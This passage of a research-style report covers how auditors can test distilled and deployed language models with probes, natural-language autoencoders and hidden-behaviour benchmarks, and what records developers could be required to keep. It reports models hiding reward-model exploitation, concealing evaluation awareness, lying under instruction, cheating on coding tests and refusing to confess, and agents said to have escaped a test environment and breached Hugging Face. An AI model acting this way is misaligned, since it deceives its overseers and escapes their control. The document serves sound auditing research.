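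Larger models may differ less from their students. Haskins and Adams devised a score for how similarly the matching parts of two models behave. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student scored 0.98, and the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95. But the score overstates agreement, since GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77.

Students can also respond differently to the same words. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured how combinations of words affect a model's score for the correct answer. For the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, the effect of the pair is

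I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

where v is the score with the other words masked. Wang and colleagues ranked all such effects and compared the top tenth in teacher and student. The overlap was 20% to 22% before distillation and 21% to 32% after it, across six methods and three students. Chance would give 10%. These effects come entirely from outputs, so the low overlap reveals nothing directly about hidden states. It does suggest that a student may answer differently from its teacher when a prompt loses a few words, which weakens the case for citing even the teacher's behavioural tests.

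In image models, the student's design may matter more than the teacher. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled the image classifier ResNet-152 into the smaller ResNet-34 and drew heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction. When the teacher's outputs made up a tenth of the loss, the coarse heatmaps fell on the labelled object slightly more than before. When the outputs made up nine tenths of the loss, accuracy and all four heatmap scores dropped. The share of the fine-grained heatmap on the object declined by at least about 8% in all five settings. A vision transformer student, which has a different architecture, improved on every score.

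Czufarow and Babin compared the heatmaps with human-drawn outlines of objects, not with the teacher's heatmaps, so a lower score does not show that the student moved away from its teacher. The students also started from weights already trained on the same images. Their results show auditors that a coarse explanation can look unchanged while a finer one gets worse.

### Passing on a circuit or a probe's knowledge

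A developer who wants the student to inherit a mechanism can add it to the loss. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, start with a circuit, a small set of attention heads that carry out a known task in the teacher. They switch off heads in both models one at a time and pair those whose removal has a similar effect on accuracy. The student then trains on

L = L_task + λ·Σ (1 − CKA(K, M)), summed over the paired heads

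CKA(K, M) = Σ_ij K_ij·M_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij M_ij²)

K_ij is the dot product of the student head's outputs for inputs i and j, after subtracting the head's average output from each. M_ij is the same for the teacher. CKA is 1 when the pattern of similarities between inputs is the same for both heads.

One task was to track which object is in which box. A Llama teacher with 8 billion parameters scored 0.85, and a student with 3 billion scored 0.72 before training. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 0.78, and circuit distillation raised it to 0.82. Pairing the heads at random lowered it to 0.63. On questions about what characters in a story believe, the difference was smaller, with circuit distillation scoring 0.65 and ordinary distillation 0.63.

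Wadhwa and colleagues also checked the internals of a 1-billion-parameter student. Average CKA with the paired teacher heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone. They then measured how much each head contributed to the answer. The rank correlation between the contributions of paired heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. This is fairly good evidence that part of the mechanism carried over, and that training on answers alone carried over very little of it.

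The method requires a circuit that researchers have already identified, and it does not ensure that the teacher's probes will work on the student. If R is a rotation and X holds a head's outputs, then (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so rotating the student's representation does not change CKA. Even with a CKA of 1, a probe saved from the teacher's head could perform at chance on the student's head.

Brown and Russell's method, PROBE-KD, transfers to the student what a probe can extract from the teacher's hidden states, without requiring the student to represent it the same way. They fitted a small non-linear probe to the hidden states of all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained an 86-million-parameter student on L_pred with α = 0.7. The table gives accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

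| Test | Teacher's answers | Probe on the teacher | Student of the teacher's outputs | Student of the probe | Student of the correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44.7% | 50.3% | 26.6% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 89.7% | 91.2% | 50.9% | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96.6% | 97.2% | 74.4% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 71.4% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 30.7% | 31.8% |

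The probe beat the teacher's own answers on every test, although the probe was trained on labelled examples and the teacher saw only five examples in its prompt. The student trained on the probe's outputs beat the student trained on the teacher's outputs on three of the four tests. Brown and Russell write that PROBE-KD consistently matches or exceeds training on correct answers, but their results contradict this for ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

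For auditing, the method has the same limit as learning from outputs. The loss uses only the probe's predictions, so a different teacher whose probe made the same predictions would produce the same student. Brown and Russell did not probe the student's hidden states. If a developer distilled a harmfulness probe this way, the student would also learn the probe's mistakes, such as treating alarming but harmless prompts as dangerous.

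### Which evidence an auditor can cite for the student

| Evidence from before distillation | What it supports about the student | What to measure on the student |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher has an unwanted behaviour | A reason to look for the same behaviour, especially with a shared starting checkpoint | The same behavioural test |
| The teacher passes a behavioural test | A weak expectation that the student will pass | The same test, including altered prompts |
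| A fresh probe finds content in the teacher | A reason to expect broad topics, and little about finer content | A fresh probe and a text-only baseline |
| Altering a head or hidden state changes the teacher's output | Nothing about which part of the student does the same work | The intervention, repeated on the student |
| A saved probe works on the teacher | A reason to try it after realignment if the developer matched hidden states | AUC on labelled examples, and a new threshold |
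| A saved probe works on the starting checkpoint | A fair chance that it still ranks prompts well | AUC on labelled examples, and a new threshold |

An auditor can more safely cite a problem found in the teacher as evidence about the student than cite a clean result. If the student turns out not to have the problem, the auditor has lost only the time it took to test for it. If a probe found no sign of deception in the teacher and the developer cites that result as evidence about the student, it may be that nobody tests the student, even though it could have acquired the behaviour from its starting checkpoint or from other training data.

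Records of a teacher's training don't always apply to its student. A log may show that the developer trained the teacher with a harmfulness head at layer 16. But if the student started from other weights and learned only from the teacher's text, the head's loss was never applied to the student's layers, so the log is no evidence that harmfulness is decodable from them.

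## What an auditor can learn from the deployed weights alone

An auditor who has only the released weights can run the model on any text, record its hidden states, alter them partway through a run and train new probes on them. The auditor lacks the deleted head, the labels it was trained on and the training records. Their absence limits what the auditor can say about how the model was trained much more than about what the model now contains.

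### Fitting and checking a fresh probe

To test for harmfulness, for example, an auditor first needs requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless, preferably in pairs with similar topics and wording, because a probe will use any difference between the two groups. The auditor then must choose a layer and a token position. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) warns that a poor choice can make a real signal look absent, and proposes a way to find good positions without labels. The auditor can also try every layer, but the best of 32 scores is partly luck, so the final score should come from examples not used to choose the layer.

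Too little data can also hide a signal. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) fitted probes to predict which tokens a model would get wrong. For a small Qwen model with 896 entries per hidden state, the probe found almost no signal with fewer than about 400,000 tokens and a clear one with more than about 540,000. The low scores varied little across random seeds, so repeating the fit would not have revealed the problem. Broad properties such as harmfulness usually need far fewer examples.

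A good probe score needs several controls. In one, the auditor refits the probe on shuffled labels, which should give an AUC near 0.5 on held-out text. Such controls are easy to get wrong. Dingeto once scored probes on hidden states taken from the next row of the dataset and expected chance performance, but the score was higher because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Taking the hidden states from rows half the dataset away brought the score down to chance.

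Shuffled labels don't rule out superficial cues, so the auditor also trains a classifier on the text alone. *From Representation to Readout* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a text in training, counts a probe as informative only if it beats a classifier based on word frequencies and surface statistics and the shuffled control stays at chance. Tsatsos found that Llama's hidden states added almost nothing to a text classifier on one set of prompts.

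The signal a probe finds in the hidden state may also be visible in the model's output. Carmichael's probe on GPT-2 had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the model's error on each token, but this fell to 0.289 after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the hidden state. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation. An auditor probing for harmfulness could check whether the probe still predicts it after controlling for the probability that the model begins its reply with a refusal.

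If the probe fails, the auditor has shown only that this kind of probe failed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe may recover structure that a linear one misses. But a powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already computed it.

The auditor can next test the probe on new kinds of input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on more data of the same kind, from strong decodability, where the same probe's output tracks deliberate changes to the input. For harmfulness, the auditor could change "kill a Python process" to "kill a person" and check that the score rises, then make harmless changes that sound alarming and check that it doesn't.

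### Altering the content

To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, the auditor has to change it. Let u be the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and m the average value of u·h over all requests. The auditor replaces each hidden state h at layer 16 with

h′ = h − (u·h − m)·u

Since u·h′ = m for every request, the direction u no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The auditor then runs the remaining layers and measures how often the model refuses. For comparison, the auditor repeats the measurement with an equally large change in a random direction.

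Adding a multiple of u to h, called steering, is a weaker test of use, because a large enough multiple may change the output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Removal can miss real use, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or recompute it later. Elazar and colleagues reduced this problem in their work on BERT by removing directions until no linear classifier could find the property.

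Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where altering a direction in a model's hidden state will matter. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B distinguished spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but altering one direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In a second model, the probe's accuracy varied by layer, but altering the single direction had no detectable effect.

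### An example with invented scores

Suppose an auditor tests a 32-layer model on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests that were not used to train the probe. The results in this table are invented.

| Step | Invented result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe at layer 16 | AUC 0.94 | The two groups differ at this layer | Whether the difference is harmfulness or wording |
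| Same procedure, shuffled labels | AUC 0.51 | The procedure does not create a signal by itself | Superficial cues |
| Text-only classifier | AUC 0.82 | Wording explains much of the probe's score, but probably not all | Whether a better text classifier would match the probe |
| New requests, with alarming but harmless ones | Probe 0.79, text-only 0.61 | Part of the signal carries over | Other languages and disguised requests |
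| Probe's direction removed | Refusals of harmful requests fall from 88% to 71% | Refusal depends partly on this direction | What produces the remaining refusals |
| Equal change in a random direction | Refusals at 87% | General damage does not explain the fall | Whether the direction also carries related content, such as alarming tone |

The fall of 17 percentage points is about six standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The auditor could reasonably report that harmfulness is decodable at layer 16 and that the model uses something along the probe's direction when it refuses. If the text-only classifier had scored 0.93, the auditor would have had little evidence that the hidden states held more than the words did. If removing the direction had left refusals at 87%, harmfulness would still have been decodable, but the auditor could not have said that the model used it.

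An ordinary model could produce the same table, so it would not show that the developer had used a harmfulness head.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

A probe detects only a property the auditor chose in advance. A natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences, and the auditor can build one without labels for that property or any part of the original training setup. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

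It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one being read, receives z and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that AV writes for h

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average hidden state. If the reconstructor has an error of 0.3 and guessing the average has an error of 1.0, the fraction is 0.7.

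Copies of the model can't do this at first, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer hidden state as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the snippet's last hidden state and the reconstructor to produce that hidden state from the summary. This typically reached a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover h, while continuing to train the reconstructor on those descriptions. The final autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

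Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so generating one for every token of a long transcript is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for several open models, which may save an auditor much of this compute. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied them without retraining to lightly fine-tuned versions of those models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

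### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. An outside auditor with only the weights could have formed the same suspicion but could not have searched the training data to confirm it.

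In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

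The researchers also looked for cases where a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. They described the hidden states at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced such a suspicion. Because one description is enough to flag a transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. To check for false alarms, the researchers applied the same rule to 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

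Making test prompts more realistic, or steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, generally moved the measure in the expected direction. That is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but its value is not the probability that the model believes it is in a test. On one evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did.

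The researchers also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (which score replies during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent with the autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the researchers read a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. The output of an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

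### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

Anthropic's researchers found that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read. One description for a passage on Korean history, for example, referred to a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect such errors, which is that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out a hidden state and still describe it wrongly.

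Dingeto measured how much the reconstruction depended on individual claims. The audit used a released autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of web text. For each claim c in a description z, a language model changed only that claim to a false alternative, and Dingeto calculated

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

where r is the reconstruction score, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a threshold. If a description names a king and replacing the name leaves the score almost unchanged, the name is not grounded, even if it is correct.

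The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words preserved 4%. The score therefore came mostly from the general meaning and hardly at all from particular facts.

Dingeto calls 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related check, the score recovered a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the check used a different procedure and a broad topic. Fresh probes recovered about 6% of specific facts after correction for chance, compared with 18% for general meaning. Many of the details were probably missing from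 the hidden state.

A grounded claim can also be false. In small models trained on artificial stories, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might name the wrong object because the reconstructor had learned to associate that name with a different feature of the hidden state. A second reconstructor that had not been trained on the pair's descriptions did not depend on those words. An auditor who trains an autoencoder should therefore also test it with an independent reconstructor.

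Better training helps with some of these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions less useful for some tasks, such as identifying when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving.

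Their tests give a mixed picture of what the method adds. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did well from the essays alone. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor the improved designs helped to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

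### Tools compared on models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) compared 13 sets of auditing tools on 56 models with known hidden behaviours. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by fine-tuning it on evasive replies or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

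An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. It did best, at 58.0%, when a second model wrote varied openings and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. The auditor doesn't need to read hidden states to do this, but does need control over the exact input, which anyone with the weights has.

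The agent's success depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned on evasive replies, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Tools that read or changed hidden states raised success on the easier group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on models trained with KTO by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. An auditor who validated a tool only on the easier models would therefore be too confident in it.

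Some failures came from the agent and not the tool. Sparse autoencoders found features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools. In other cases the internal evidence helped a great deal. On a model biased against AI regulation, the success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 with a sparse autoencoder. All the behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than a problem that developed gradually over all of training.

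Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a different test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, finds an odd behaviour in a model's replies, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs over 30 new replies. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function had misleading parameter names. A second AI agent then read the original transcript and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this agent could also use an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about hidden states), a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

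None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript, and this held across two target models, three families of predictor and many settings. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tools helped the agent in some cases, as with the misleading parameter names, and misled it about as much in others.

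Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic often uses tools that describe hidden states to ask questions no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. They still regard causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive until an experiment supports them. An auditor with the weights can often run that experiment by editing the prompt and sampling again. The descriptions are most useful for deciding which experiments to try. An audit that relies on them should also report what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

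### Signs of earlier training

Whether a model now holds some content is a separate matter from how the content got there. In October 2026, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked how large an internal difference has to be before it counts as evidence of training. They used a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B to list the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each of two layers, that were most strongly active together. They defined the distance between two models' lists, E and E′, as

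D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

If two lists contain 10,300 distinct pairs between them and share 9,700, the distance is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058. The researchers then compared the distance between the original model and a trained one with the distance between reruns of the same training from different random seeds.

| Training | Distance between two reruns | Distance from original to trained model | Trained models beyond the rerun range |
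|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

This test clearly detected supervised fine-tuning, gave a borderline result for DPO, and did not detect light GRPO, although GRPO had improved the model's performance on its task. A small distance is therefore poor evidence that no training took place.

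The test also needs the original checkpoint and many reruns. With k reruns, an original model that was no different from another rerun would still be the odd one out by chance with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1). Four reruns can't bring this below 1 in 5, however large the distance, and reaching 5% takes 19. An auditor with only a released model has neither the original checkpoint nor the recipe for the reruns. Even with both, a large distance would not show that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues tested that directly and got mixed results.

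Other methods recover more specific facts about fine-tuning. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a network to tell from the weights which matrices a developer updated. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) aims to recover the subject area of the training data from the fine-tuned model, and *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different data sources. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of test models. It compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning and could also question the model. An auxiliary loss is harder to identify than data, topics or altered weights because it may use the same data as the main loss and change the same weights.

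A readable signal in the deployed weights isn't reliable evidence that a model was trained with an extra head, probe or loss. In April 2026, Carmichael compared models from the Pythia family, which were all trained by ordinary next-token prediction. With confidence and length controlled for, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error was about 0.10 in three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in six models with other shapes. One of the three had a correlation of 0.31 early in training and lost most of it later, while its perplexity continued to improve. Two models of the same shape from different developers also differed, with correlations of 0.313 for Mistral 7B and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B.

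Carmichael concludes that architecture and training recipe together determine whether the signal survives. Most of the Pythia shapes had only one training run, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern. Either way, the signal varied widely without any loss designed to preserve or erase it, so an auditor could not infer from a strong or weak signal that such a loss had been used.

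Finding that probes detect some words more accurately than others would be better evidence. In Dingeto's model with 64 designated words, fresh probes detected those words almost perfectly but reached an AUC of only 0.81 on a group of other words. An auditor who found a similar gap in an unfamiliar model would have reason to ask about auxiliary heads. But the auditor would have to guess which words to test, and the gap disappeared when Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the heads.

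Even a complete record of how the weights changed may not identify the loss. For a simple training step with learning rate η, the change is

Δθ = −η·(∇L_task + w·∇L_aux)

The deployed weights contain only the sum of the changes made by all the training losses. A weight may have moved by 0.5 because the task loss contributed 0.3 and the auxiliary loss 0.2, or because the task loss contributed all of it on different data. For example, a developer could include text in which the word "harmful" or "harmless" follows each request, and training with the ordinary next-token loss might then separate the two kinds of request at layer 16 without an auxiliary head. Unusually large changes in layers 1 to 16 would not prove that such a head was used, since a developer can also produce them by using a lower learning rate for the later layers.

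An auditor who suspects that a developer used a particular loss can test for it with the starting checkpoint, the data and the training code. The auditor would train several models with the loss and several without it, then measure how far each had moved from the starting checkpoint. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the loss made no difference, four models of each kind would give two non-overlapping sets of distances with a probability of at most 1 in 35. If the sets didn't overlap, and the released model's distance fell within the range for models trained with the loss, that would be reasonable evidence that the developer had used it, provided that the auditor had matched the rest of the developer's training setup.

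## Whether audits should require developers to keep these components

Usually only the developer has the records an auditor would need to test for a suspected auxiliary loss. A developer also has little reason to keep a head or probe after removing it from the release, so an auditor who asks for it a year later may find that it no longer exists. A law or an audit contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep records. Such requirements could range from a few lines of disclosure to a second trained model.

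### Five possible duties

| Duty | Audit question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the component existed | Did an additional loss train this backbone? | Whether the disclosure is true, and what the loss did |
| Keep the component's weights | What did the developer's reader compute from a hidden state? | Whether it worked, and whether its error reached the backbone |
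| Keep it with the matching checkpoint, labels, data split and loss settings | Can an outsider reproduce the developer's reported result? | How the model would have turned out without the component |
| Train a small comparison model without it | What did the component change? | Whether the same holds at full size |
| Deploy the model with it attached | What does the reader show during real use? | How the component affected training |

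An auditor learns little from being told only that a component existed. For the harmfulness head at layer 16, a useful disclosure would include the layer, the source of the labels, the weight w and the training steps during which the loss applied. It would also include whether gradients from the head's loss reached the backbone and how much training followed the head's removal, since ordinary fine-tuning can quickly erase what a head made readable. Developers could use the same form to list any probes they had used as penalties. Disclosing these details takes almost no work, but an auditor cannot confirm them from the released weights.

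Keeping only the head's weights is of little help to the auditor. The auditor can apply v and b to the deployed model, but poor performance may be due to drift, erasure or a head that never worked. Keeping the matching checkpoint as well removes that ambiguity because it produces the hidden states the developer trained the head on.

The labels and the data split are just as important. Suppose a developer trained a head on 4,000 of 5,000 labelled requests, and the head memorised those 4,000 but was right on only 60% of the rest. An auditor who received all 5,000 without the split would measure an accuracy of (4,000 + 600)/5,000, or 92%. With the split, the auditor would test only the 1,000 held-out requests and find 60%.

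A comparison model shows what the component changed, as Dingeto's control models did for the RECAP heads. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes about 1% of the compute to train. But small models can mislead. One side effect of Dingeto's heads appeared only in the smallest models. If the developer added the head late in training and still has the checkpoint from just before that point, a better option is to repeat only the last phase from that checkpoint, without the head.

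Keeping a linear head on the deployed model adds very little computation. A head with 64 outputs adds about 262,000 multiplications per token to the model's about 8 billion, an increase of 0.003%. However, anyone who downloads an open model then also gets the head, and can check which changes to the model or the prompt lower the head's score. The operator would also have to retest the head after every update.

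### What the records take up

A linear head with 64 outputs on hidden states of 4,096 entries has 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the head takes up about half a megabyte, and a checkpoint with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, about 30,000 times as much.

| What the developer keeps for an 8-billion-parameter model | Size |
|---|---|
| Linear head with 64 outputs | 0.5 MB |
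| One million labelled requests of 2 kilobytes each | 2 GB |
| One checkpoint | 16 GB |
| One checkpoint and a decoder as large as the model | 32 GB |
| One checkpoint from which training can resume exactly | about 80 GB |
| Twenty such checkpoints | about 1.6 TB |

AdamW, the usual training algorithm, stores two 32-bit running averages for every weight, which account for 64 of the 80 gigabytes. An auditor needs these averages to repeat training steps but not to read hidden states. Without them, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 terabytes.

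Developers may already be keeping some heads without intending to. Checkpoints saved for resuming training normally include the head's weights, because otherwise the head would have to be retrained from scratch. Developers often remove the head only when they export the backbone for release. Requiring them to keep selected training checkpoints would therefore preserve many heads without a separate rule.

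Storage is cheap compared with the rest of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting between a few weeks and a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Guarding the records probably costs more than storing them, since a stolen checkpoint gives the thief a working model.

### Reproducing claims and investigating incidents

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on the company's statements. An auditor at the second level works for months, draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, and could, for example, report having independently reproduced the company's capability evaluations. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels, which would detect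 most or all deliberate concealment, are not yet feasible.

Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe partly because a harmfulness head scored well at layer 16. If the head, its checkpoint or its test data is gone, the auditor can measure whether harmfulness is decodable today but must take the developer's word for the original result. The audit of that claim then can't get past the lowest level. Keeping the whole set of records also lets an auditor realign a saved probe.

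Brundage and colleagues think auditors may need access to materials such as checkpoint histories, training documentation, test datasets and scoring rules, but they do not mention heads or probes. They also suggest that auditors in the most demanding audits sample these lineage records at random, and draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. This encourages companies to open their records but gives them much less reason to keep them, because a developer that routinely deletes heads can truthfully say it has none to hand over.

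After an incident, an investigator may want to know whether the developer missed a warning. A newly trained probe can show that the model's hidden states contained a sign of trouble, but the investigator needs the saved probe, its threshold and the model version it ran on to determine whether the developer's own monitor would have raised an alarm.

Keeping these components is of little use if auditors don't have access to the model. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not have run a saved probe on it even if OpenAI had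 kept one.

Criminal investigators face a related problem, because they may not know which traces of a model's development to look for. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists such traces, based on 20 existing accounts of how organisations build AI systems. For model development, the list includes the final model, training checkpoints, the base model, training parameters, training metrics and code, but not auxiliary heads or probes. An investigator who followed it could still find a deleted head in an old checkpoint and its loss term in the code. *FALC* also lists backups and version histories, which may hold files the developer has deleted elsewhere. But a probe a researcher fitted separately, after training, might not be in any of these places.

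### How far an auditor gets without the old parts

Requiring developers to keep a probe achieves less if an auditor can easily build something as good. Goyal and colleagues measured how simulated auditors' performance changed with how much of the model they could see, how many queries or transcripts they had, and how large a detection network they could train. The researchers ran each combination of these resources 64 times.

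| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger detector |
| Detect a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing more of the model's internals |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Seeing one hidden layer |

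On the first task, a larger detector reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between the groups is a property of the model's outputs, which every auditor could see.

In the lie detection test, a system prompt instructed the model to answer questions either truthfully or deceptively, and the detector never saw that prompt. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUC by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 labelled transcripts and one hidden layer, the detector reached an AUC of 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, it reached 0.90, and with both it reached 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

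These results weaken the case for keeping the probe itself, because an auditor with the weights and a hundred good labelled examples can build a new one that detects the same kind of lie quite well. Since the new probe depends on those examples, the results also strengthen the case for keeping them. They can be hard to recreate. Labelling these transcripts, for instance, required knowing what each model answered when it wasn't lying.

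The same detectors did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On those lies, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, at 0.49 and 0.47. With access to hidden layers, training on more examples of the old kind of lie made performance on new kinds slightly worse on average. A developer's saved lie detector could therefore have an excellent score on its original test and still be useless for the lies an auditor is investigating. A fresh probe trained on the same examples would have the same weakness, so the auditor needs examples of the behaviour in question.

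Goyal and colleagues did not give any auditor a deleted head, an earlier checkpoint or training records. Their study therefore shows how far an auditor can get without these things, but not how much access to them would help. Goyal and colleagues suggest that later work could treat training data, logs and documentation as further resources.

### Objections to a duty to keep

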